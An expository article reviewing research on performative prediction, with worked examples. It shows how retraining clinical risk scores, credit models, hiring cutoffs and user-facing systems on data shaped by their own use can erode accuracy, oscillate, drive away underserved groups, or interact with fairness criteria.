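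### Successful treatment makes danger signs look harmless

Suppose a hospital's emergency team can treat 100 patients a month. Each month, 100 patients have internal bleeding, and treatment by the team lowers their death rate from 40% to 10%. Another 100 are very frail, and treatment lowers their death rate only from 20% to 18%. The hospital fits a model to records from before the team existed, then refits it every month. The team treats the patients with the highest predicted risk.

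| Version | Predicted risk, bleeding | Predicted risk, frail | Team treats | Deaths | Deployed loss | Loss of the next refit before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | Bleeding patients | 30 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | Frail patients | 58 | 0.239 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 40% | 18% | Bleeding patients | 30 | 0.170 | 0.125 |

Under the first version, only 10% of the bleeding patients die, so the refit assigns bleeding patients a low risk. The new model matches the records exactly and appears to cut the loss from 0.170 to 0.125. After it is deployed, the team moves to the frail patients, deaths nearly double, and the loss rises to 0.239. If the hospital had kept the first version, deaths would have stayed at 30.

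The first version also predicts that 40% of the bleeding patients will die when only 10% do, so it looks inaccurate even while it is saving lives. *Validation is not enough* calls this problem label feedback. A warning score prompts earlier treatment, which changes the outcome the hospital later uses to audit the score. The hospital may then conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it.

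In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of this effect in records from King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can indicate a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat, but it predicted death no better than chance. Age, which is untreatable, was a far stronger predictor. They argue that successful treatment breaks the link between a warning sign and death, so a model trained on such records may pick out patients who will die whatever doctors do. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the records don't show how many anaemic patients would have died without treatment.

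The effect also occurs only if the treatment works. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials in which alerts for acute kidney injury changed what clinicians did but did not improve patients' outcomes. Such alerts prevent few bad outcomes, so they leave few misleading records.

Some medical predictions make themselves come true. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts death and so leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose 70% of a group of patients would die with treatment and all of them would die without it. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever the predicted risk is at least 70%, everyone in the group dies. The refitted model then predicts a 100% risk of death, and its deployed loss is zero. If the same patients were treated, the best possible prediction would have a loss of 0.21. Withdrawing treatment therefore gives the lower loss, even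 though 30% of the patients would have survived with treatment.

### Why scores can swing between refits

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the problem to the timing of medical records. Suppose a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely. Doctors take patients off it, and admissions fall. Analysts then fit a new score to the prescriptions from before the doctors intervened and the admissions from afterwards, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

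Their model has three kinds of features: those nobody can change, such as age, those doctors can change, such as medication, and those that affect risk but are missing from the score's data. A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the patient's risk. Let h(ρ) be the patient's actual risk when doctors see a score of ρ. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next score is

ρₜ₊₁ = h(ρₜ).

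Since h slopes downwards, exactly one score is stable. The slope of h there is the feedback strength μ, which is negative, as in the traffic forecast. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope is −1 or steeper, scores that don't start at the stable value never settle and end up alternating between two values. They also prove that the scores converge if doctors respond weakly enough to the score and risk responds weakly enough to treatment. So retraining is less likely to settle when doctors rely heavily on the score and their treatments work well.

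The paper's example of an intervention shows how large the swings can be. A patient's risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum of two features, and doctors who see a score of ρ change s by 3 − 6ρ. Patients with scores above 50% get extra care and those below 50% get less than before, because the hospital is redistributing limited care. A patient with s = 1 had a risk of 73% before anyone used a score. Successive perfect refits give this patient scores of 73%, 40%, 83%, 28% and 91%, and eventually alternate between 15% and 96%. When the score is 96%, treatment lowers the actual risk to 15%. The next version therefore predicts 15%, doctors withdraw care, and the actual risk rises to 96%.

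Even when the scores converge, the result may not be good for patients. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which the stable score does not minimize bad outcomes for a given treatment budget.

They also show that a better method of fitting can produce a worse model. The first model in their simulation is crude. It assigns a score of 73% to every patient whose s is above zero and 20% to everyone else. Its replacement is a logistic regression, which has the correct mathematical form for untreated risk. If nobody acts on the scores, the crude model's scores differ from the true risk by 0.124 on average, and the replacement's by 0.056. But if doctors act on the crude scores and analysts fit the replacement to the resulting records, its error is 0.197 against the risks of treated patients and 0.215 against their untreated risks.

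The replacement does badly because the interventions cancel almost all of the relationship between features and outcomes. With plenty of data, it would give most patients a score between 50% and 57%, although their untreated risks range from about 12% to 88%. On current records, it would still look better than the crude model, whose error there is about 0.38. Liley and colleagues therefore advise comparing old and new models on the same data before blaming a drop in performance on the new model.

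### Retraining intensive-care models after use

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured the effect in simulations based on about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The patients and their original outcomes were real, but the researchers simulated the use of the models. When a simulated alert saved a patient, they changed the recorded death to a survival, which they call a label inversion. They tested effective intervention rates from 0 to 75%, where the rate is the share of correct alerts that clinicians follow and that prevent the outcome.

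In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model to predict death, simulated its use in the next period, and retrained it on the altered records. After each update, they reset the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model gives no alert. The table compares retrained models with models trained on unaltered records.

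| Measure | No effect on patients | 5% of correct alerts prevent death | 50% of correct alerts prevent death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity after one retraining | 0.44 | 0.27 | – |
| Average specificity over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. Of every 1,000 survivors, 730 would set off a false alarm instead of 560. AUC, which measures ranking quality, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

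The 39% figure comes from a single retraining, and the average loss at the same intervention rate was 20%. Averted deaths may not explain the whole loss, because these simulations also included neglect. In them, 1% of the patients correctly classified as safe died because the model had drawn attention away from them. Such patients look healthy, so catching 90% of deaths requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. However, Vaid and colleagues conclude that retraining harms the model even with little or no neglect.

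The second scenario shows that using one model can make the training data for another less reliable. The researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. In the new model's training data, 404 of the 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could prevent the death. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the first model averted 18 of these deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. At 50%, it averted 185, and specificity was 0.54. A new model can therefore have this problem before a hospital first uses it, if an earlier model influenced the outcomes in its training data.

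In the third scenario, the two models ran at the same time without retraining. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. Fewer than 1% of the 23,053 predictions for each outcome became invalid when clinicians acted on 10% of correct alerts, but between a quarter and a third did when they acted on 75%. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second. For the third, it reports a fall of 1% to 28% in the share of all predictions that were both still valid and correct.

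Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections: giving the model data on which patients clinicians had acted on, and removing those patients from the training data. In the first scenario, the corrections mostly restored one measure of the balance between correct alerts and false alarms, but not specificity. Removing patients also leaves fewer examples of serious illness. Both corrections require a record of which predictions clinicians followed, and hospitals often don't keep one.

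### How often do alerts avert the outcome in practice?

The simulations depend heavily on the effective intervention rate, which hospitals rarely know. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated this rate for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and they were more likely to take further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment, when they agreed.

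Of the simulated rates, 10% came closest to the field data. In retraining simulations based on those data, a single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes add up over repeated retrainings. Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate seemed to help, although some of them would have been fine anyway.

Vaid and colleagues found a much larger effect, even though they assumed that only 5% of correct alerts would prevent death. The two studies used different models, patients and outcomes, and the Toronto researchers report the AUC, which can hide a large rise in false alarms at a particular threshold. But the AUC also fell by almost 10% in the intensive-care simulation, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference. The Toronto result suggests that a hospital should estimate its own intervention rate before assuming that one retraining will do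 serious damage. However, the result comes from a simulation of one hospital with a measured intervention rate, not from patient outcomes after a real update.

### Applicants adjust the features that count

Patients could also learn which features affect a model's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that someone who wants follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms to get a high-risk score. The standard example of such strategic behaviour comes from lending, where an applicant who games a credit score changes only the features, whereas medical treatment changes the outcome.

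In the credit simulation described earlier, Perdomo and colleagues derived the response from a trade-off. An applicant wants a low predicted chance of default, so the benefit of changing features from x to x′ depends on how far the weighted sum θ·x′ falls. The cost of the change is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The best response for the features an applicant can change is

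x′ = x − εθ.

If the lender gives more weight to the number of open credit lines, every applicant reduces that number by ε times the extra weight, but their chances of default stay the same. A larger ε means that applicants can change the number more easily, and ε is also the sensitivity in the convergence theorem.

A one-feature version shows how retraining can converge when ε is small but not when it is large, as in the simulation. Let x be an applicant's number of credit lines, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let the amount the lender loses on each loan, relative to the average, be x plus noise. The lender predicts θx, with no constant term. When applicants respond to θ, the best refit is 1/(1 + ε²θ²), and the deployed loss of θ, apart from noise, is (1 − θ)² + ε²θ⁴.

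Suppose ε = 3 and the lender starts with θ = 1, the correct weight when nobody games the score. Applicants lower x by 3, and the deployed loss is 9. On these data x looks almost useless, so the refit cuts the weight to 0.1. Applicants now have little reason to lower x, so it becomes informative again, and the next refit raises the weight to 0.92. That refit has a loss of 0.08 on the data used to fit it, but after deployment applicants game the score again and the loss rises to 6.4.

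| ε | Weight after many refits | Deployed loss | Optimal weight | Lowest deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0097 | 0.981 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.590 | 0.289 |
| 3 | Alternates between 0.873 and 0.127 | 5.24 and 0.76 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

In this example, retraining converges when ε is below 2 and ends in a cycle when it is above 2. A lender that ignored the feature would have a loss of 1, so at ε = 3 every second refit is about five times worse than having no model.

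Adding a constant term to the model would solve the problem here. All applicants shift their feature by the same amount, so their order stays the same, and the lender could correct for the shift in one refit. The lender could not fully correct for it if some applicants could change the feature more easily than others, because the reported number would then reflect both an applicant's risk and their skill at gaming.

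The convergence theorem holds for any response that satisfies its conditions. The credit results come from simulations that use real people's features but assume how those people respond. Every simulated applicant knows the lender's weights and faces the same costs, whereas real applicants may know little about how a lender scores them. The simulations therefore show how a large ε would affect retraining, but they don't measure ε in any actual credit market.

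### Workers train only if it pays

In hiring, people can respond by changing the outcome itself. A worker who learns a skill becomes more productive, which raises their test score. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) study this case in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, using a labour-market model that Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993.

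Each worker takes a test with score X, and the employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff θ. Skilled workers tend to score higher, but no cutoff separates the two groups perfectly. Workers differ in what it would cost them to become skilled. A worker trains only if the cost is less than the wage w times the increase in the chance of being hired. If G(c) is the share of workers whose training cost is at most c, the share who become skilled is

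π(θ) = G(w[P(X > θ | skilled) − P(X > θ | unskilled)]).

A cutoff that everyone passes gives workers no reason to train, and neither does one that nobody passes.

A reactive employer chooses the best cutoff for the current workforce, hires, observes the next workforce and adjusts. This is retraining, so any cutoff the employer settles on is a stable policy. An anticipating employer accounts for π(θ) and chooses the optimal policy. In game theory, this is the strategy of a leader who moves first, knowing how others will respond.

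The difference is largest when an unskilled hire costs the employer nothing. Suppose 25% of workers are skilled, and the current cutoff passes 75% of skilled workers and 50% of unskilled ones. If each skilled hire earns the employer 1, the employer earns 0.19 per worker in the market. Since unskilled hires are free, the best refit to this workforce is to drop the cutoff and hire everyone, which would earn 0.25. But then nobody in the next workforce has a reason to train, so the share of skilled workers and the employer's earnings both fall to zero.

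The table continues this example, with a wage of 1 and training costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a cutoff θ, a share 1 − θ² of skilled workers and 1 − θ of unskilled workers pass. The last column is average pay minus training costs.

| Cost of an unskilled hire | Employer | Cutoff | Skilled workers | Employer's earnings per worker | Workers' net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reactive | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
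| 0 | Anticipating | 0.39 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | Reactive | 0.23 | 18% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | Anticipating | 0.42 | 24% | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The collapse to zero depends on the extreme assumption that unskilled hires cost the employer nothing, when an employer normally has to pay them. If unskilled hires cost even a little, the reactive employer keeps a cutoff and some workers train.

Somerstep and colleagues prove more general results for markets with high and low wages. Under their conditions, the share of skilled workers is always higher with an anticipating employer than with a reactive employer whose retraining has settled. When wages are high, the anticipating employer also earns more by at least a fixed proportion. For instance, if at some cutoff the pass rate of skilled workers is more than 50 percentage points above that of unskilled workers, the anticipating employer earns at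 least 50% more. When wages are low, the theorem guarantees only that it earns no less, and the advantage may be small. Low wages also make retraining more likely to settle, because workers respond less to each change in the cutoff.

These results are theorems about a model, and they hold under specific conditions on wages, profits and test quality. Somerstep and colleagues say that justifying those conditions for a particular labour market would require fitting the model to real data, and that such studies are relatively rare. They give no field evidence that employers who anticipate workers' responses do better.

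They also simulated a more detailed market, in which skill varies continuously instead of being present or absent. Anticipating employers again earned more, and in most cases their workers were more skilled. But workers were better off overall with reactive employers, counting both pay and the cost of acquiring skills. The table has the same pattern: the anticipating employer sets a higher cutoff, so more workers pay for training and fewer get jobs. In a version with two groups of workers and wages set by competition, anticipation did not noticeably reduce discrimination either.

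## What does repeated retraining do to groups the model serves badly?

People can also respond to a policy by leaving, as when speakers with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies how such departures affect later retraining. As speakers leave, their group supplies less data, so its speech counts for less in training, its error rate rises, and more of its members leave.

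Let Nₖ(t) be the number of users in group k in round t, and Rₖ the group's average loss under the policy in use. A share ν(Rₖ) of the group stays for the next round, and this share falls as the loss rises. If bₖ new users also join each round, the group's size follows

Nₖ(t+1) = Nₖ(t) ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

The operator then refits the policy to minimize the average loss over its current users. Unlike in the basic distribution map, the data now depend on earlier rounds, because this round's users depend on last round's.

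### The average improves as a group disappears

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example without new arrivals. To illustrate, suppose an app suggests replies to messages and uses one formality setting θ, between 0 and 1, for all users. Group A wants 1, group B wants 0, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the setting they want. The best refit sets θ to group A's share of users, which starts at 70%. After each round, that share rises by a tenth of the amount by which group B's loss exceeds group A's.

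| Round | Group A's share (and θ) | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Average loss, current users | Average loss, original users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 74.0% | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.192 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 0.045 | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 84.6% | 0.024 | 0.715 | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.078 | 0.256 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.299 |
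| 7 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 0.300 |

By the seventh round, group B has left and the app has a perfect score on the remaining users, but its loss on the original mix of users has risen from 0.21 to 0.30.

Most of the apparent improvement comes from people in group B leaving. After the first policy has driven some of them away, its deployed loss is 0.194. Refitting lowers this to 0.192, and deploying the refitted policy lowers it to 0.169 because more of group B leaves. In the earlier examples, the shift term cancelled the gain from fitting. Here both terms are negative, so an operator who correctly measured the deployed loss every round would see nothing wrong.

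### When an even split is unstable

The app started with unequal groups, but the loop can also begin from an even split. Suppose K groups have equal sizes and the same loss R. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this state is unstable, for losses with enough curvature, if

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| S/K > 1.

The left side is the factor by which a small imbalance grows each round. Its first term is the imbalance that remaining users carry over. The second term comes from refitting. In it, ν′ is the change in retention per unit of loss, and S measures how strongly a refit trades one group's loss against another's.

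In their example, two groups want −1 and +1, the loss is again squared distance, and ν(R) = e⁻ᴿ. At θ = 0, both groups have a loss of 1, so ν and |ν′| are both 0.37. With S = 4, the factor is 1.10, and an imbalance doubles about every seven rounds. Equal numbers of new users still join each group, so neither group's size drops to zero, but one group's share shrinks towards zero as the other accumulates users.

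An even split can be more stable when users leave more readily. With ν(R) = e⁻²ᴿ, newcomers make up most of the users each round, so the factor is 0.68 and the imbalance fades. If the loss is absolute distance instead of squared distance, no retention function makes the even split stable, because the best θ is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's preferred value as soon as that group has one more user than the other.

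Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of equal size for which a single classifier worked well. Random variation made one group slightly smaller, and the refits began to favour the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### Training for the worst-served group

One remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest average loss over many possible reweightings of the data. If every group makes up at least a fraction a of users, the operator can allow all reweightings within a chi-squared distance of (1/a − 1)². These include putting all the weight on a single group, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss. The operator needs to know a lower bound on group size, but not who belongs to which group. In practice, training ignores cases with a loss below some cutoff η and minimizes the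 average squared excess above it.

In the app example, this method sets θ to 0.5. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, and the split stays at 70% to 30%. An operator judging by average loss would reject this policy, since plain refitting starts at 0.21 and ends at zero.

In the classifier simulation, worst-case training kept accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test, accuracy for the smaller group was still 75% when it made up only 1% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share stays above a threshold *a* if its loss stays low enough in every round, though they acknowledge this condition is hard to verify in practice.

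They then tested text prediction with human participants. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, in five mixes of African-American English and Standard American English. Paid participants retyped ten tweets from one of the two varieties with a model's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 responses to estimate satisfaction and retention for each mix, then simulated repeated retraining.

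For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. A group that gains b users per round and retains a fraction ν of its users settles at b/(1 − ν) users, so this increase in retention would double its long-run size. However, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a variety of English, and nobody actually left a service over repeated rounds. Participants' comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so satisfaction did not depend only on the loss used in training.

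Because the method never identifies the groups, it may protect the wrong people. It can give extra weight to a well-served group with a few very high losses, to corrupted data, or to an attacker's entries. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the group that needs protection may not be the one with the highest losses.

### Do fairness criteria stop people leaving?

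An operator who knows the groups could instead require each refit to treat them equally in some respect. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) test four such criteria in *Group Retention When Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, using a model where a policy accepts everyone above a cutoff. The first criterion uses the same cutoff for both groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates. Equal opportunity requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome, for instance accepting the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. Equalized loss requires the same average loss in both groups.

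Suppose people leave because of errors. Zhang and colleagues prove, under certain conditions on the scores and starting group sizes, that if one group has lower retention under any of the first three criteria, its share keeps falling until it settles at a lower level. As the other group grows, it has more influence on the next choice of cutoffs. Equalized loss avoids this because it equalizes the quantity that makes people leave.

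For example, suppose a policy satisfies statistical parity by accepting half of each group, but misjudges 10% of group A and 40% of group B. If everyone it misjudges leaves and 100 people join each group every round, group A settles at 1,000 people and group B at 250. If 40% is the lowest error rate possible for group B, equalizing loss would require raising group A's error rate to 40%. Both groups would then settle at 250 people, with group A served worse than before and group B no better.

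In simulations, the first three criteria often left a system with mostly one group, even when more people from the other group were arriving. The right criterion depends on why people leave. If rejected loan applicants leave whether or not the rejection was a mistake, equal acceptance rates would keep retention equal across groups, but equalized loss might not. Zhang and colleagues show how to derive a suitable criterion from a model of departures, but an operator rarely knows that model fully.

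### Criteria that hold in training and fail in use

A criterion can also fail when nobody leaves. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) studies two more criteria. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates. Equal predictive values requires positive predictions to be right equally often in both groups, and negative predictions to be as well. Both criteria depend on outcomes, and many predictions are meant to change decisions that affect outcomes.

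In one simulation, a model predicts from income whether a loan applicant will become a homeowner. Among low-income applicants, 81% become homeowners if they get a loan and 30% if they don't. Lenders initially approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, so about 45% become homeowners. The model predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, so it is right about 55% of the time in each group.

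Suppose lenders use the predictions to find applicants who need help, and raise approvals for low-income applicants in the poorer group to 90%. About 76% of them become homeowners, so a negative prediction is right only 24% of the time in that group, while it is still right 55% of the time in the other. The model no longer has equal predictive values because the poorer group's outcomes have improved. Violating a fairness criterion is therefore not in itself evidence of harm, and an operator who refits the model to restore the criterion may be correcting for the intervention's success.

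Demographic parity still holds in this setting because it compares predictions without using outcomes. It could fail if the policy changed who applied or what features they had. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual criteria, which replace the recorded outcome with what would have happened under a fixed decision, such as no loan. These criteria still hold when lenders change their decisions, provided the population stays the same. But nobody observes what would have happened to a borrower without the loan, so the operator has to estimate it.

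A fairness criterion that still holds after deployment may also miss the inequality that prompted it. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, discuss a proposed Austrian system for predicting long-term unemployment. It would have offered only limited support to people with poor prospects, and it lowered the predicted prospects of people with care obligations, a category the system applied only to women. They argue that an agency should forecast how such a policy would change the gap in re-employment between men and women. Checking before deployment whether the predictions satisfy a fairness criterion does not provide that forecast.

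The changes a policy causes can sometimes make fairness easier to achieve. When two groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect predictor generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across the groups. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), incentives change how people behave, which can bring the groups' rates together and remove the conflict, but this can require treating the groups differently.

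### Which methods still work under repeated retraining?

A stable policy can be unfair even if each group's size is fixed. In another example by Jin and colleagues, applicants in two groups have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Group A makes up 70% of applicants and can inflate its scores by 0.2 times the cutoff, while group B can add only 0.01 times the cutoff.

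At a cutoff of 0.5, the policy wrongly accepts 10% of group A and 0.5% of group B. Retraining raises the cutoff to 0.625, where it is stable. The policy then makes no errors on group A, but it wrongly rejects 12% of group B, who barely inflate their scores. The overall error rate falls from 7.2% to 3.6%.

In the final version of the paper, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask which fairness methods an operator can add to every refit while still letting retraining settle. One standard method penalizes the variance of the groups' losses. In their example, group A's loss is (1 + θ)² and group B's is (1 − 2θ)². Both losses are 1 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2, so the penalty is zero at both points, although the second policy is far worse for everyone. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the objective already loses the curvature that the convergence theorem requires, and with a much heavier penalty it has two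 separate low points. Jin and colleagues also report a simulation in which retraining with this penalty did not converge.

In their second example, which concerns worst-case training, one group wants +1 and the other wants −1, and a higher θ attracts more of the first group. Each round, the operator finds the weights that are worst for the current policy and fits the next policy to them. The policy then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. This cycle depends on using weights from the previous policy. If the operator solved the full worst-case problem, in which the weights respond to every candidate policy, the solution would be θ = 0 and retraining would converge immediately. So the example does not rule out the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, though that method has no general guarantee of convergence either.

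Jin and colleagues propose three alternatives, each with an adjustable strength ρ:

- A group-level penalty adds ρ times the average of the groups' squared losses, weighted by group size.
- A sample-level penalty adds ρ times the average squared loss of individual cases, so it needs no group labels.
- Reweighting multiplies each group's weight by 1 + ρ times its loss in the previous round.

The two penalties keep the objective's curvature because they discourage high losses, whereas the variance penalty discourages differences. Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with any of the three converges if

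ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1,

where β̃ is the smoothness β increased by an amount that grows with ρ. They also assume that the problem meets their convergence condition without a fairness method. Stronger fairness therefore requires weaker feedback. With reweighting, if β, γ and the largest possible loss are all 1, the limit on ε falls from 1/3 at ρ = 1 to 1/7 at ρ = 5. For the penalties, if the steepest slope of the loss is also 1, it falls from 1/6 to 1/22.

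In this version of the theorem, ε also limits how strongly one round's data depend on the previous round's. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the app example, where group shares carry over in full. With a group-level penalty of ρ = 1, group A's share would rise from 70% to 72.5% in the first round instead of 74%. Even with an unlimited penalty, it would rise to 71.4%, so group B would still disappear.

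Jin and colleagues prove that, for two groups whose sizes depend on their losses, a stronger group-level penalty never widens the loss gap at the stable policy. The proof assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss and that a wider loss gap leads to a wider size gap. When ρ is small, the reduction in the loss gap is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares. That product is 0.21 for a 30% minority and about 0.02 for a 2% minority, so, other things being equal, the same penalty has less than a tenth of the effect for the smaller minority. The penalty may therefore have little effect if an operator waits until the disparity is obvious.

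The experiments combined synthetic or real data with simulated responses. When the task was to estimate an average for two groups, all three methods narrowed the gap in loss over 30 rounds, and reweighting did best. On credit records divided by age, the gap stayed close to 0.047 with reweighting or the group-level penalty. The sample-level penalty cut it to roughly 0.03, but the average loss rose from about 0.625 to about 0.65. The 2024 version also tested a small neural network on handwritten digits, which the theory does not cover. Stronger settings narrowed the gap there too, but at ρ = 0.3 reweighting and the group-level penalty did not settle within 50 rounds.

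## Do fairness constraints raise or lower the loss that comes later?

A fairness constraint changes whom a lender accepts, and each loan changes the borrower's prospects for the next one. So a constraint can affect later losses even if no group leaves and the lender never refits. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If an applicant repays with probability p, the expected change is

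75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers their expected score by 15 points, even though they will probably repay.

Lenders are usually more cautious than that. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. A lender that only maximizes profit will then reject everyone whose expected score would fall. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's average score if its break-even point is above the point at which loans start to help borrowers. A fairness constraint can make the lender approve applicants who fall below both points.

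### The same rule can help or harm

Suppose repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in group A and from 75% to 100% in group B. With no constraint, the lender accepts everyone above 80%, which is 20% of group A and 80% of group B. If it accepts the top share s of group A, the group's average score changes by

s(75 − 112.5s).

Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship an outcome curve. In this example, the curve peaks at 12.5 points when the lender accepts a third of the group, and falls below zero when the lender accepts more than two thirds. Without a constraint, the average gain is 10.5 points.

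Now suppose the lender chooses the most profitable policy that satisfies a required fairness criterion. The table compares demographic parity (equal acceptance rates) with equal opportunity, which Liu and colleagues define as equal acceptance rates among applicants who would repay.

| Group A's share of applicants | Group A accepted, demographic parity | Average score change | Group A accepted, equal opportunity | Average score change |
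|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | +12.5 | 31% | +12.4 |
| 20% | 50% | +9.4 | 41% | +11.8 |
| 5% | 70% | −2.3 | 51% | +8.8 |

When group A is small, bad loans to its members cost the lender little in total, while turning away good applicants from group B costs a lot, so the lender satisfies demographic parity mostly by lending more to group A. Equal opportunity does less harm because group A's likely repayers are mostly near the top of its range, so the lender can match the two groups' rates with fewer risky loans.

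Neither criterion is better in general. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can also lower a group's average score. It can even make the lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. This can happen when inequality within that group is so great that the lender already accepts a larger share of likely repayers from it than from the other group.

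*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* compared lending policies on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, assuming that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity did not lower that average, because the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even and so lent less overall. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximization did not lower the group's average score in either case.

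The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because it then lends that group too little and extra loans can help more. The model also leaves out any direct harm from rejection, so the effect of rejection appears only as a widening gap between the groups.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would accept a third of group A if the limit allowed it. Its profit per group A applicant would fall from 0.10 to 0.06 of what a repaid loan earns. But the lender would need an accurate model of how loans change scores, which enforcing an acceptance rate does not require.

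### When a fairer policy also costs the lender less

Liu and colleagues track borrowers' scores. Valdrighi and colleagues also track the lender's later loss, and ask whether a fairer policy could leave both borrowers and the lender better off after deployment.

Their lender chooses a fairness weight λ_F between 0 and 1, then finds the policy that minimizes

(1 − λ_F) × (lender's loss) + λ_F × (unfairness)

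on existing data. On those data there is a trade-off, since raising the weight never lowers the lender's loss and never increases unfairness. After deployment, however, each policy faces the population it has shaped. Valdrighi and colleagues call a weight dominated if another weight then does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

Their argument concerns the break-even applicant, whom the lender can accept or reject at the same expected cost. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, this applicant has a repayment chance of 5/6, or 83.3%. The argument has three steps:

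1. A small fairness weight lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group. The lender accepts some people just below break-even, at almost no cost.
2. Some of these people become profitable customers. Suppose repaying raises a break-even borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. That loan earns 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average. The borrower gets that far with probability 5/6, so the expected later gain is 0.33. If the borrower defaults instead, the lender rejects the next application and loses nothing more.
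3. The borrowers do not face more rejections. Without the first loan, their scores could not have risen, so the lender would have rejected them again. With it, those who repay get another loan, and those who default are at worst rejected next time.

The second step requires that accepting a break-even applicant leaves them in a state that is cheaper for the lender than rejecting them. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the expected gain is

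c(p⁺ − p*),

where c is the cost of a default, p* is the break-even chance and p⁺ is that applicant's chance after one repayment. The gain is positive whenever repayment makes the next repayment more likely.

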